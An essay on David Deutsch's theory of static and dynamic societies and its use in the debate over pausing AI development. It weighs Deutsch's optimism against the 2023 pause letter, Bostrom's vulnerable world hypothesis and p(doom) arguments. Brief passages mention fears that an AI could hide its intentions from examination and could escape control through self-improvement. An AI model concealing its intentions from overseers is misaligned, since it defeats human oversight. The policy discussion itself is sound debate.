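# David Deutsch's theory of static and dynamic societies and its use against AI pauses

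## How ideas keep a society static or let it change

The physicist David Deutsch builds on Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then look for faults in their guesses. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) applies this view to whole societies. He argues that most societies in history hardly changed because their ideas survived by disabling people's ability to criticize them, and that the West since the Enlightenment is the one lasting exception.

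An AI pause would stop people from building artificial intelligence above some level of capability, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Supporters fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Deutsch's theory bears on the proposal because a pause forbids a line of research, and if he is right, societies that forbid inquiry lose the means of finding their own mistakes. Deutsch's book has admirers among the people who build AI. Colwell (2025) reports in *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Spectator, that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls it his favourite. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* includes unease about the dangers of AI among the beliefs that Deutsch's ideas can dispel.

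Deutsch worked out most of the theory long before this dispute, in *The Evolution of Culture*, an essay he wrote in March 1994 but didn't publish until 2023. The book's chapter of the same title revises the essay.

### How a meme passes from one mind to another

Deutsch takes the word "meme" from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A meme is an idea that people copy from one another. Someone holds it in mind and acts on it, and someone else picks it up from the action, so it alternates between being a memory in a brain and being behaviour. People can't see into one another's heads, so an idea that no one acts on doesn't spread. Genes, by contrast, can be copied without being used. A cell copies all its DNA, so a gene for mending bones passes down even through people who never break one.

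To spread from one person to the next, a meme must therefore cause its holder to act in a certain way, and that action must lead an onlooker to form the same idea and act on it too. Most ideas fail at one or the other. Schools work hard to pass on algebra, and Deutsch remarks that if copying were easy, every adult would by now be a proficient algebra teacher.

An observer sees only behaviour and has to guess the idea behind it. *Book Review*, a long online summary, gives the example of a student who learns a theory from a lecture but can't repeat one sentence the lecturer said. These guesses can be wrong, and people also change ideas on purpose. In the 1994 essay, Deutsch reckons that we try out thousands of ideas in imagination for each one we test in practice. This makes it puzzling that any idea lasts for centuries.

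The version of an idea that spreads best takes over a population, even if another version is more useful, so usefulness alone does not solve the puzzle. The essay gives the example of a bird species that would be most numerous if every pair nested in April, when food is plentiful. Birds that nest in March take the best sites, so their genes spread and the species ends up less numerous. Ideas can likewise spread while harming the people who hold them.

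### Two ways for an idea to last

An idea can last because people who criticise it still find it true or useful. Deutsch calls this a rational meme, and his example is Newtonian mechanics. Newton wrote it in Latin and in his own notation. Later physicists recast it in new concepts, taught it to students of different ages and in a different order, and eventually kept it only as an approximation. The knowledge lasted even though no particular wording or classroom ritual did, because people with very different purposes kept finding that it worked.

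An idea can also last by disabling its holders' ability to criticise it. Deutsch calls such an idea an anti-rational meme. For example, children who ask why they must do something hear "because I say so", and later give their own children the same answer. Deutsch writes that until recently adults lied to children about sex in a way that instilled the very shame that would make those children tell the same lies later.

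An anti-rational meme can be false and still contain a lot of knowledge. Deutsch imagines a story about a hobgoblin that frightens children so much that they grow up to frighten their own children with it. The hobgoblin does not exist, but the story has to fit real weaknesses of the human mind, or it would have died out. True ideas don't always spread rationally either. A taboo can keep people away from a poisonous fruit just as well as understanding the poison can, but only the understanding leads to further changes in the society. People who understand the poison soon think of giving it to their enemies, or discover that a small dose is pleasant or cures something, and each new use changes the society a little.

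### Why punishment is not enough

Deutsch calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice. Kings die and plagues pass, but morals, tools and ways of earning a living stay much the same. Experts can date an Old Stone Age tool by its shape only to within many thousands of years, because designs changed so slowly. They can date a Roman tool to about a century, and a future historian will be able to date a modern car to within a decade. In a dynamic society, ideas change quickly, and the dominant ones are rational memes, which survive by withstanding criticism.

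Deutsch thinks stasis needs explaining because people everywhere suffer and want to suffer less. Sooner or later somebody thinks of an easier way to grow food and tells their family, who tell their friends. If people throughout a society kept sharing such ideas, within a few generations they would transform it. Since this hardly ever happened, something must have prevented it.

Deutsch thinks a society stays static mainly because the way it raises children stops most new ideas from occurring to anyone. Taboo and punishment deal with the rest, but he thinks they are too weak to keep a society static on their own. No rule can specify behaviour completely, and nobody can tell beforehand which small departure from custom will lead to others. Once a second person prefers the new way, it is also very hard to stop a third from hearing of it.

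A small calculation, which is not Deutsch's own, illustrates how upbringing and enforcement combine. Suppose that in a community of 1,000 adults, 10 people a year try a new practice. The number of lasting changes per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that survives suppression. If one attempt in 1,000 survives, there are 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 changes a year, or one a century, and many people live and die without seeing any. If one in 10 survives, there is one change a year, or about fifty in fifty years of adult life. To keep the slower rate by punishment alone, the authorities have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If they stop only nine in ten, the rate stays that low only if the community makes one attempt every ten years instead of ten a year.

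The theory is vaguest about how upbringing achieves this. In 1994 Deutsch blamed coercion, by which he meant making children do things against their will, though he added that his argument did not depend on it. In the book he drops that answer, says that the details vary, and describes people who judge themselves by how well they conform, so that they feel shame when they depart from custom. In both texts he insists that the damage is narrow. Making followers unable to stop performing its practices helps a religion spread, but making them fearful of everything, or ready to believe anything, would leave them open to rival religions. Deutsch sees this inability in parents who have lost their faith and still send their children for religious instruction.

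Static societies also let a small class of rulers, clerics or scholars be a little creative, so that someone can deal with the new problems that arise whatever people do. This is risky, because according to the essay nearly all successful revolutions from within grew out of ideas from members of such a class.

### Why creativity came before innovation

If our ancestors lived for so long with almost no innovation, it is odd that they evolved the ability to innovate. Natural selection cannot favour an ability for benefits that come 100,000 years later. Deutsch discusses this problem in the chapter "The Evolution of Creativity", which *Book Review* quotes at length, along with the question of how people copy ideas that they never observe. He thinks both have the same answer, which is that people needed creativity to acquire the ideas already around them.

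Deutsch contrasts this with how apes learn. He draws on the psychologist Richard Byrne, who showed how apes can learn complicated sequences of action by breaking behaviour into parts, without understanding what each part is for. Human memes have content that can't be learned this way. A child has to work out what the adults mean, and a child who guesses well learns the language and customs sooner. But guessing an existing idea uses the same faculty as thinking of a new one, so selection for faithful learners produced, as a by-product, people who could have changed their society.

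A static society cannot simply destroy its children's creativity, because children need it to reconstruct the society's memes. Their upbringing has to leave them inventive enough to work out what their elders expect but unable to think of anything better, which is why Deutsch stresses how finely tuned the damage to their creativity is.

### The unfinished change in the West

Deutsch guesses that Galileo and Newton ended stasis in Europe for good. Their discoveries became rational memes that the older ideas could not dislodge. They helped to found a lasting "tradition of criticism", Popper's term for customs and institutions that keep a society open to correcting its ideas. Deutsch calls the whole replacement of anti-rational memes by rational ones "the Enlightenment", and thinks it is far from complete. In 1994 he counted science and the conduct of politics as mostly rational, but did not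 say the same of marriage, employment or raising children.

He also thinks the mixture is unstable. Parents who half believe in a religion neither drill it into their children nor leave them free to judge it, and what the children receive drifts from one generation to the next. Useful knowledge gets lost, such as moral rules that people had learned only as part of a faith. Rational institutions are also at risk, because the habits of tyranny stay in people's minds after a tyrant falls and can wreck whatever comes next. Deutsch therefore wants people to replace anti-rational memes piece by piece, and warns against trying to finish the Enlightenment in one revolutionary effort.

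### Athens, Florence and Easter Island

The West had forerunners that were briefly open to change. Deutsch usually contrasts Athens, where criticism and innovation flourished for a time, with Sparta, which suppressed change. According to a line from the book in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*, "Sparta has no philosophers" because a philosopher's job is to understand things better, and the Spartans did not want that kind of change. In Florence under the Medici, artists and scholars also came to think they could improve on the ancients, until the friar Savonarola gained power in the 1490s and his followers burned books and paintings.

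Easter Island is Deutsch's example of a society that failed. In his review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Michael Berry (2011) describes how Deutsch contrasts two broadcasters' accounts of the island. David Attenborough presented it as a magnificent civilisation that fell because it destroyed its environment. Jacob Bronowski thought the rows of near-identical statues showed that the islanders had stopped having ideas, and compared the statues to "frozen frames in a film that is running down". Deutsch sides with Bronowski. He thinks the loss of the forest was one more problem, and the islanders failed because they could not create the knowledge to solve it. Both accounts assume that the society collapsed by itself, but a study of ancient islanders' DNA by Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024, found no sign of a population crash before Europeans came.

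Deutsch concludes from such cases that static societies eventually perish. Every society meets unforeseen problems, and one that cannot produce new knowledge will at some point meet a problem that its old knowledge cannot solve. This is why he treats "sustainability" as another word for stagnation, as Horgan notes in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*. However, the argument does not establish how soon a static society will perish. Stone Age ways of life lasted for tens of thousands of years, while the dynamic West has existed for about four hundred.

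### Does the history fit?

Deutsch argues that sustained growth of knowledge leaves unmistakable traces and that earlier societies left none, so "we can deduce without historical research" that they were either static or short-lived. This deduction establishes that knowledge did not keep growing, but it cannot establish that anti-rational memes were the reason. Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* for *Physics Today*, makes a similar but milder criticism. Barnum agrees with Deutsch that social science must treat reason as a force in human affairs, but thinks he may jump to conclusions from it too quickly.

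In The New York Review of Books, the physicist Freeman Dyson called Deutsch's account narrow, a "Whig history" in which human destiny is the triumph of British ideas and institutions. He regretted that Deutsch leaves out China, whose governments have run large social experiments for thousands of years. Deutsch could fairly reply that state experiments are not a tradition of criticism, but China is still a large omission because his claim covers every society before the modern West.

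Berry asks how Deutsch would classify the medieval Islamic societies, and earlier Indian ones, that made discoveries in optics and mathematics centuries before Europeans made the same ones. The question is hard for the theory. Al-Khwarizmi wrote on algebra in Baghdad in the ninth century, and Ibn al-Shatir revised the models of planetary motion in Damascus in the fourteenth. That period is longer than the time from Galileo to the present, though it spans several cities and dynasties. A familiar explanation, given at the foot of the essay *Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity*, would suit Deutsch's theory, but the dates count against it. It blames the decline of science on the theologian al-Ghazali, who held that God, not fire, makes cotton burn. He died in 1111, two centuries before Ibn al-Shatir was born.

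Deutsch could answer that these scholars were the privileged few whom static societies allow to think, while ordinary life around them stayed the same. That may be true, but an English farm labourer in 1700 would have noticed little of Newton's work either, and Deutsch dates the end of stasis from Newton. Berry suggests that the Islamic and Indian innovators had too few colleagues for a culture of collaboration to develop, an explanation that does not assume their societies damaged anyone's mind.

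Other explanations of slow change have the same advantage. The historian Kevin Jon Fernlund, in P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies*, borrows Deutsch's terms but argues that caution made sense before science, when people had no way to test whether a new idea was true or useful. If the village of 1,000 adults suppressed nothing, but only one new practice in 1,000 worked better than the old one, the result would again be one lasting change a century. Deutsch concedes that members of a static society have good reason to fear change. During the Black Death, the new ideas that spread best in Europe were to kill Jews, to crowd into churches and to flog oneself. He blames people's lack of practice in criticism, whereas Fernlund's explanation is that they had no means of testing ideas.

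The anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further and attributes human success to faithful copying. One example in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Joseph Henrich* is cassava, a root that causes cyanide poisoning unless the cook follows some ten steps of preparation. A cook who dropped a step because it seemed pointless might notice nothing for years. Foragers lived for thousands of years in places where stranded European explorers starved. Deutsch does allow that taboos preserve useful truths, though they also block improvement. But Henrich's account casts doubt on the claim that a habit of unquestioning imitation must have become established by harming people.

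Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, is closer to Deutsch than any of these. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he too traces modern growth to a change in beliefs, above all the belief that useful knowledge can improve human life. But he gives a political explanation for how such beliefs survived. Between 1500 and 1700, Europe had many rival states and one network of scholars who wrote to each other across the borders. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could move, or print the book elsewhere, and censors could not coordinate to suppress an idea everywhere at once. On this account, a larger share of variant ideas survived in Europe because of weak enforcement, a factor Deutsch ranks as secondary, and this did not require an earlier change in how children were raised.

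### Two kinds, or two ends of a scale?

*Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity* argues that there was no sudden break. Telescopes required centuries of improvement in glass and craft, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham had observed systematically, and thirteenth-century writers already discussed how to test a hypothesis by experiment. If people in the seventeenth century had found a new way of thinking, the essay argues, it should have spread quickly to all the sciences, but it did not. On this view, progress follows an exponential curve, which looks flat for most of its length.

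Deutsch concedes much of this. He writes that presumably no completely static society has ever existed, and that either kind of meme can survive in the "wrong" kind of society. He needs the narrower claim that the middle of the scale is unstable, and simple arithmetic (again an illustration) shows how a gradual change could produce a break. If each lasting change prompts an average of *r* further ones, and *r* is below 1, a single change leads on average to 1/(1 − *r*) changes, counting itself, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. Tools, printing and tolerance could have raised *r* slowly for a thousand years, as the gradualists say, and the effect would still look like Deutsch's step. Neither side has measured anything like *r*, so the arithmetic shows that the two accounts can be compatible but doesn't confirm either.

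### Can anyone recognise an anti-rational meme?

This explanation can be circular. If we infer that an idea disables criticism because it is bad and has lasted, we cannot then use that power to explain why it lasted. Deutsch's example of Latin in British private schools is close to circular in this way. He reasons that pupils must leave school either keen on Latin or somehow unable to bear the thought of their children missing it. Since few stay keen, he tentatively infers psychological harm. He does not consider that parents may simply want what employers and universities reward.

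The essay also offers better tests. Deutsch advises being suspicious of any complex behaviour that people repeat accurately from one generation to the next, and more suspicious if it thwarts their own aims or continues after its stated justification has gone. But long repetition and lost justifications would also pick out the preparation of cassava. The most telling evidence is how the idea spreads, especially whether people who question it are punished or shamed, and whether its holders can give reasons and change their minds when the reasons fail. On that evidence, a church that expels doubters fits Deutsch's description, but an opinion that its holders defend in open argument does not, however mistaken it may be.

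## Deutsch's own case against halting AI research

Deutsch's objections to halting AI research come less from his theory of static societies than from another chapter of the book, "Optimism", and from brief remarks in 2023. He has not set them out as a single argument. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, so forecasts of doom are prophecy. Deutsch argues this in "Optimism", and he applied it to AI while talking to the psychologist Steven Pinker in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast from 2023.
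2. Safety comes from knowledge, so standing still is not safe. This is also from "Optimism", where Deutsch attacks the precautionary principle, the rule that an action with unknown and possibly grave effects should wait until someone shows it to be safe.
3. Delay forgoes benefits. Deutsch told Pinker that he doesn't want to lose ChatGPT because somebody thinks it will kill us. A fuller version appears in a reply to the 2023 call for an AI pause that is probably, but not certainly, his.
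4. Bad actors ignore a moratorium and catch up. Deutsch told Pinker that they would ignore it, and the point about catching up is from the same reply.

Deutsch does not call an AI pause a step towards a static society in any of these places. He comes closest in *The Bright Side*, a published extract from "Optimism". There he lists the precautionary principle among the forms of pessimism found in almost every society, and guesses that the return of pessimism ended every enlightenment before ours. Others infer that this applies to an AI pause.

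### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch takes the first step of his argument from Popper. History depends partly on what people discover, and nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow, since knowing it would mean they had already discovered it. So nobody can foresee events that new discoveries will strongly affect. Deutsch therefore distinguishes prediction, which follows from what we now know, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer can predict an eclipse, but a person asked in 1900 what knowledge would supply the world's electricity in 2000 would never have named the properties of the uranium atom, as Deutsch pointed out to Pinker.

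In "Optimism" he uses this distinction against the astronomer Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Century* (2003) gave civilisation about even odds of surviving to 2100. Rees feared, among other things, that terrorists or careless laboratories would release engineered diseases. Deutsch replies that the outcome depends on knowledge that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can state the odds. He adds that such forecasts tend to be pessimistic, because we can picture today's dangers growing but not the solutions nobody has thought of yet.

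This is a good objection to probability estimates that cover a whole century, but it is weaker against a conditional argument, such as the claim that if engineers train a system on a rough measure of what they want, it will learn to satisfy the measure at their expense. That claim explains how present methods work, and people can criticise and test it. Deutsch accepts such arguments. He told Pinker that it is reasonable to discuss what will happen if somebody makes a computer that does a particular thing. Also, if discoveries are unpredictable, nobody can know that the protective ones will come in time.

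### Why Deutsch thinks waiting is not safe

Deutsch's principle of optimism is that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He reasons that if the laws of physics permit something, then given enough time and resources, only not knowing how can stop people from doing it. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids turning that object into the same person in good health, so a cure exists for someone to find. He told the science writer John Horgan that the principle also covers war.

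Deutsch calls optimism a way of explaining failure and denies that it is a prophecy of success. When we fail, he writes, it is because "we did not know enough, in time". His principle could therefore be true even if a civilisation died out, because the knowledge that would have saved it might have come too late.

Deutsch uses it mainly against the precautionary principle, the rule of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He argues that people who follow this rule assume their existing knowledge will protect them. But ships also sink on ordinary voyages, and protection against any disaster takes knowledge that somebody has to create. If earlier shipbuilders had obeyed the rule, there would be no trusted ship designs to fall back on.

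Deutsch illustrates the optimist's attitude with a story. A condemned prisoner wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that year the king might die, the prisoner might escape or learn a conjuring trick, or the horse might talk. The prisoner can't know which idea will save him, but he would be foolish to plan as if none will.

But the prisoner is already under sentence of death, so he loses nothing by gambling. Deutsch thinks civilisation is in a similar position, since an asteroid or a plague will strike eventually. Whether that counts against a short pause depends on how soon one is likely to strike. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of time our species has survived to estimate that natural causes probably have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending it in any given year.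 Over six months that is less than 1 in 174,000. Natural hazards therefore give little reason to refuse a six-month pause, although standing still is dangerous in the long run, as Deutsch says.

Rees wrote in the New Statesman that the yearly risk from asteroids is the same for us as it was for the Neanderthals, while the hazards people create are now far greater. In a debate with Deutsch, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), he described himself as optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. He can accept that every problem has a solution and still doubt that governments will use it.

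### The letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first signatures, and The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reported that the total later passed 30,000.

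The signatories held that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. This is close to the precautionary principle, which one signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cited by name in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He added that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but that AI had progressed unexpectedly fast and this had changed his mind.

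The reply that is probably Deutsch's begins "Not signing." The copy in circulation names no author. The site that hosts it also carries a 2024 post under Deutsch's name, and the reasoning matches his, but neither proves he wrote it. The writer reads the letter as a demand that we make nothing "whose effects we can't prophesy", and says the first step would be to give totalitarian governments and organised criminals a chance to catch up. He expects AI to cause problems, but thinks that after a six-month pause we would face the same problems in a worse form, and would have lost six months of benefits and, eventually, lives. He compares the signatories to Darwin, who was right to expect his theory to have profound and unpredictable effects but wrong to delay publishing it.

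The claim that the problems would be worse in six months is a forecast, and the writer concedes that the size of the benefits is unknowable too. He also doesn't address the signatories' request that laboratories and outside experts spend the pause writing shared safety rules. The signatories did not ask for most AI research to stop. If safety comes from knowledge, spending six months seeking knowledge about safety is a way to make progress.

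Whether that would work depends on where such knowledge comes from. Pinker said in the dialogue that many harms of AI probably can't be anticipated until people build the systems, and Deutsch agreed about present-day AI. On that view, a pause on new systems also delays finding out what is wrong with them. Supporters of a pause think researchers still have plenty to learn from existing systems. A six-month pause would have tested this without a long delay, but The Decoder reports that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

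The same institute's later statement is closer to what Deutsch argues against. In 2025 its signatories called for a ban, with no end date, on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As the Center for AI Safety quotes the statement, the ban would last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely.

### What Deutsch allows, and his worry about bad actors

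Deutsch does not oppose every moratorium. Walker asked Deutsch and Pinker whether they could name a case where it would be reasonable to halt or slow a technology. Pinker suggested gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. Deutsch first distinguished halting research from keeping it secret. He said the Manhattan Project had to be secret because a weapon that everybody has is not much use. Asked about halting research altogether, he said there could be such a case, though he couldn't think of one. He then allowed that gain-of-function research might be an example "under some circumstances".

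Deutsch's reservation was that not everybody will obey a moratorium, and that bad actors certainly won't if disobeying gives them a military advantage. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Researchers have complied when there was less to gain from disobeying. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments on combining DNA from different species, and laboratories generally waited until a conference the next year set safety rules. AI has obvious military uses, so his worry applies to it.

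Supporters of a slowdown now largely accept the point. Fortune (2026) reports that a July 2026 letter from employees of the leading AI laboratories called for international coordination to build tools that could be used to slow development. Experts told the magazine that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories want the same rules for everyone and a way to verify a slowdown. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world may at some point need to pace the advance of AI. A slowdown that binds rivals equally would give them no head start, though governments may not be able to enforce one.

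Deutsch is also less dismissive of delay when he talks about nuclear weapons. Pinker wondered whether the world might have avoided them if nobody had paid for the Manhattan Project. Deutsch thought that holding back would only have delayed other countries by a finite amount of time. Yet he also said that nuclear weapons in the hands of "the good guys" have given us "decades of leeway" to deal with hostile states. If gaining decades was worthwhile there, an AI pause could be worthwhile even if it only gains time.

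### Does any number concede the argument?

Walker also asked about "p(doom)", the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction. Some well-informed people give high figures. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

Deutsch thinks that anyone who estimates the probability that AI will end the human race walks into a trap. Answering zero implies that no evidence could ever change your mind. If you give any other number, even one in a million, the questioner can reply that this is much too high for human extinction, that the loss would be infinite, and that you must therefore do whatever they ask. He says the real probability is unknowable, so the whole argument is about what somebody believes.

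The trap works only if the loss is infinite, as an invented example with finite losses shows. About 60 million people die each year, or 30 million in six months. Suppose AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, so a six-month pause would lead to 3 million more deaths, and suppose extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive. On average, the pause would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 3 million ÷ 8 billion, which is 0.0375 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,700.

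Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million can still reject the pause, because even if it removed all the risk, it would save 8,000 lives on average and lose 3 million. So a risk estimate above zero is not enough to prove the pessimist right. Deutsch's complaint is fairer against people who count future generations. With ten trillion future lives at stake, removing a one-in-a-million risk saves ten million on average, more than the 3 million lost to the pause.

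The example also shows that the debate should be about how much a pause would change the risk, rather than about p(doom). Even someone who agrees with Irving's 50% should reject a six-month pause if the risk would still be 50% afterwards, or if less careful developers would use the time to take the lead.

Deutsch would reject the whole calculation, because nobody knows how many deaths AI would prevent or how far a pause would cut the risk, and the result depends heavily on these guesses. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, for example, the break-even point falls to 0.00375 percentage points. His model for deciding without probabilities is Kennedy's plan to land people on the moon, which required alloys not yet invented and solutions to problems not yet encountered. Nobody could calculate the plan's chances, but people could still judge the reasons for thinking the goal was good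 and the problems could be solved.

However, even if people refuse to give numbers, a laboratory must still either train its next system now or wait. If it goes ahead, its managers are betting that waiting would not have reduced the danger enough to justify the delay. Pinker took a middle position. He thinks that stating a number disciplines people who would otherwise be swayed by a vivid story, but that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" they may just be picking numbers at random.

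The moon programme is also an awkward example to cite against stopping. In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts on the ground. NASA flew no crew for twenty months while its engineers redesigned the capsule, and later landed astronauts on the moon.

### Mistakes that leave no survivors

NASA could learn from the fire because almost everyone survived it. AI-risk advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and needs special restraint, reply to Deutsch that some mistakes leave nobody to learn from them. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted the reasoning behind the 2023 letter but could imagine supporting a pause later, for example after AI had caused a major tragedy. That approach is sensible if the first tragedy is limited enough for people to survive and learn from it.

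Nuclear weapons research involved both a mistake that could be corrected and the risk of one that could not. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected, and they corrected their theory. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that such an explosion could not set the atmosphere on fire. If they had been wrong, nobody could have corrected the mistake.

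The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) generalises this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials. Physicists did not know beforehand that making one would be hard, so he thinks we were lucky. He considers stopping invention unrealistic and instead proposes slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He also discusses far stronger policing and global government.

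Deutsch's theory allows for a "black ball", an innovation that destroys the civilization that invents it. In "Optimism" he says that an innovation can do unlimited good but only finite harm, unless it destroys the growth of knowledge itself. Human extinction would end that growth, so the disagreement over pausing AI is about whether AI could be such an innovation and what to do while nobody knows.

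Deutsch does not seem to have answered Bostrom directly. The closest he comes is his remark about the leeway that nuclear weapons provide, which addresses only part of the problem. Fear of retaliation may restrain a government from using a biological weapon, but it cannot prevent a laboratory accident or deter a person who wants to die. Deutsch said that we must eventually find a way to spread the Enlightenment to bad actors, "otherwise we're doomed".

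His theory suggests a better answer, though he has not given it. Whether an invention is a black ball depends on what else people know. A plague that would have emptied a medieval city may be manageable in a country with vaccines, so further discoveries can make a black ball less harmful. But the protective knowledge has to come first, which is why Bostrom wants to influence the order of discoveries.

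Deutsch also doubts that AI could get out of control quickly. He told Pinker that a machine improving its own hardware would need to do experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. That delay would give people a chance to notice trouble, if the early signs were visible and people were willing to act on them. The argument does not cover disasters that require no better hardware, such as a person using AI to design a virus.

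People do not always need a disaster to find an error. The physicists who studied the atmosphere worked on paper, using a good theory of nuclear reactions. Deutsch thinks there is no comparable theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. He compared AGI safety research to research on the safety of starships, whose technology nobody knows. In 2023 he saw no sign that AGI was near, so he thought there was nothing yet to make safe. Bengio saw the same lack of understanding as a reason to slow down, because the laboratories were already building systems they did not understand.

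## Whether restricting AI would make a society static

Many opponents of AI bans warn of stagnation, but few use Deutsch's theory of static societies, even when they cite him. Anyone who applies the theory to AI has to explain how a rule about one technology would make change everywhere else too slow for people to notice, or would stop people from questioning the rule.

### Who warns of stagnation

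Brett Hall, a podcaster who explains Deutsch's ideas, made a series of videos criticising *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Lawfare that each step was the team's best guess about what would come next. An admirer who wrote up Hall's case calls such forecasting prophecy. The admirer also says that the big laboratories could shape regulations that "freeze the field", and that innovation would move to countries with looser laws. But if research moves abroad, the country with strict laws falls behind while the rest of the world keeps changing.

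In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) treats stagnation as the enemy. He lists Deutsch among the "patron saints" of his movement and quotes him on our duty to be optimistic, a line that closely follows a passage of Popper's. He writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI are a form of murder. But he means economic growth, while Deutsch's theory is about whether people can criticise their ideas. Japan's economy hardly grew in the 1990s, but the Japanese went on arguing and inventing. Andreessen also says that a campaign to demoralise society goes by names such as "risk management" and "tech ethics", although looking for faults in a technology is part of what Popper meant by a tradition of criticism.

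In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch uses the precautionary principle against its supporters. He suggests that past civilisations would always have gained from more knowledge, so a cautious person who can't be sure that ours is different should choose innovation. That is a good reason for a society to keep innovating in general, but it doesn't settle what to do about one dangerous invention, since a society can restrict that invention and go on innovating elsewhere.

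Other writers fear a ban without relying on Deutsch. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought a lasting ban would probably need a worldwide police state. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, worried that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would raise the risk of "permanent tyranny". Barnett and Belrose give the most detailed accounts of how restricting AI might lead to something like a static society.

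### Would a pause ever end?

Barnett argues that governments would tend to extend a temporary pause. Many AI-risk advocates fear that an AI could hide its intentions even from close examination. If companies must prove that a system has no such intentions, Barnett doubts that they could do it in six months, or perhaps even in decades. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so companies could suddenly train much more powerful systems when it ended. The government would then have more reason to be nervous than when the pause began.

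Some past restrictions on technology have lasted, and others were soon lifted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government suspended its oldest nuclear plants for three months. It then decided to phase out nuclear power, and the last German plants closed in 2023. Many countries banned cloning human beings after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and those bans are still in force. But the 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different species ended the next year, after biologists agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, California. The American government stopped funding certain gain-of-function studies in 2014 and lifted that pause in 2017.

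The DNA moratorium was easier to end than the cloning bans because the biologists feared a physical hazard, which experiments could test. They let low-risk experiments continue, and when these turned up no unusual dangers, the authorities relaxed the rules. Opponents of human cloning object partly on moral grounds, which no experiment could remove, and the bans prevent anyone from lawfully testing its safety by trying it.

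An AI pause partly resembles each case. Like the biologists, its supporters mostly fear a hazard that evidence could help assess. But the pause would prevent anyone from building the systems they fear most, so researchers would have to study weaker systems and hope that what they learned also applied to stronger ones. A government could therefore lack the evidence it needed to end the pause, particularly if it insisted on proof.

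### One field or all of them?

A ban can last for decades without making a society static. Nobody in the United States started building a nuclear power plant between 1978 and 2013. No law forbade it, but regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. Reactor design suffered, and most countries that build plants today still use reactor types that date from before 1970. But during the same years Americans got personal computers, the internet and mobile phones.

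*Safe stasis fallacy* uses nuclear power to argue that holding back a technology does not keep the rest of society as it was. Demand for electricity kept rising, so where campaigners blocked nuclear plants, people burned more coal. This is a fair warning against assuming that a halt is safe. It also counts against the claim that a halt makes society static, because society kept changing, in this case for the worse.

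AI may be a special case because people can use it in almost every kind of work, including research. According to *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, stopping it would mean "shutting off the source of nearly all growth". A reader replied that even if basic AI intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, economic growth would still rise above 5% a year as people adapted existing AI to robots and other uses.

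Even if the reader is wrong, losing growth is different from becoming static. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy would grow by 10% a year with unrestricted AI and by 2% a year without it. Over a lifetime of 70 years, output would grow nearly 800-fold with unrestricted AI and fourfold without it. People would lose almost all the wealth they could have had, which would be a serious objection to the restriction. But they would still notice a fourfold rise within their lifetimes. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the pace of the world before industry, output would rise by only 7% in a lifetime.

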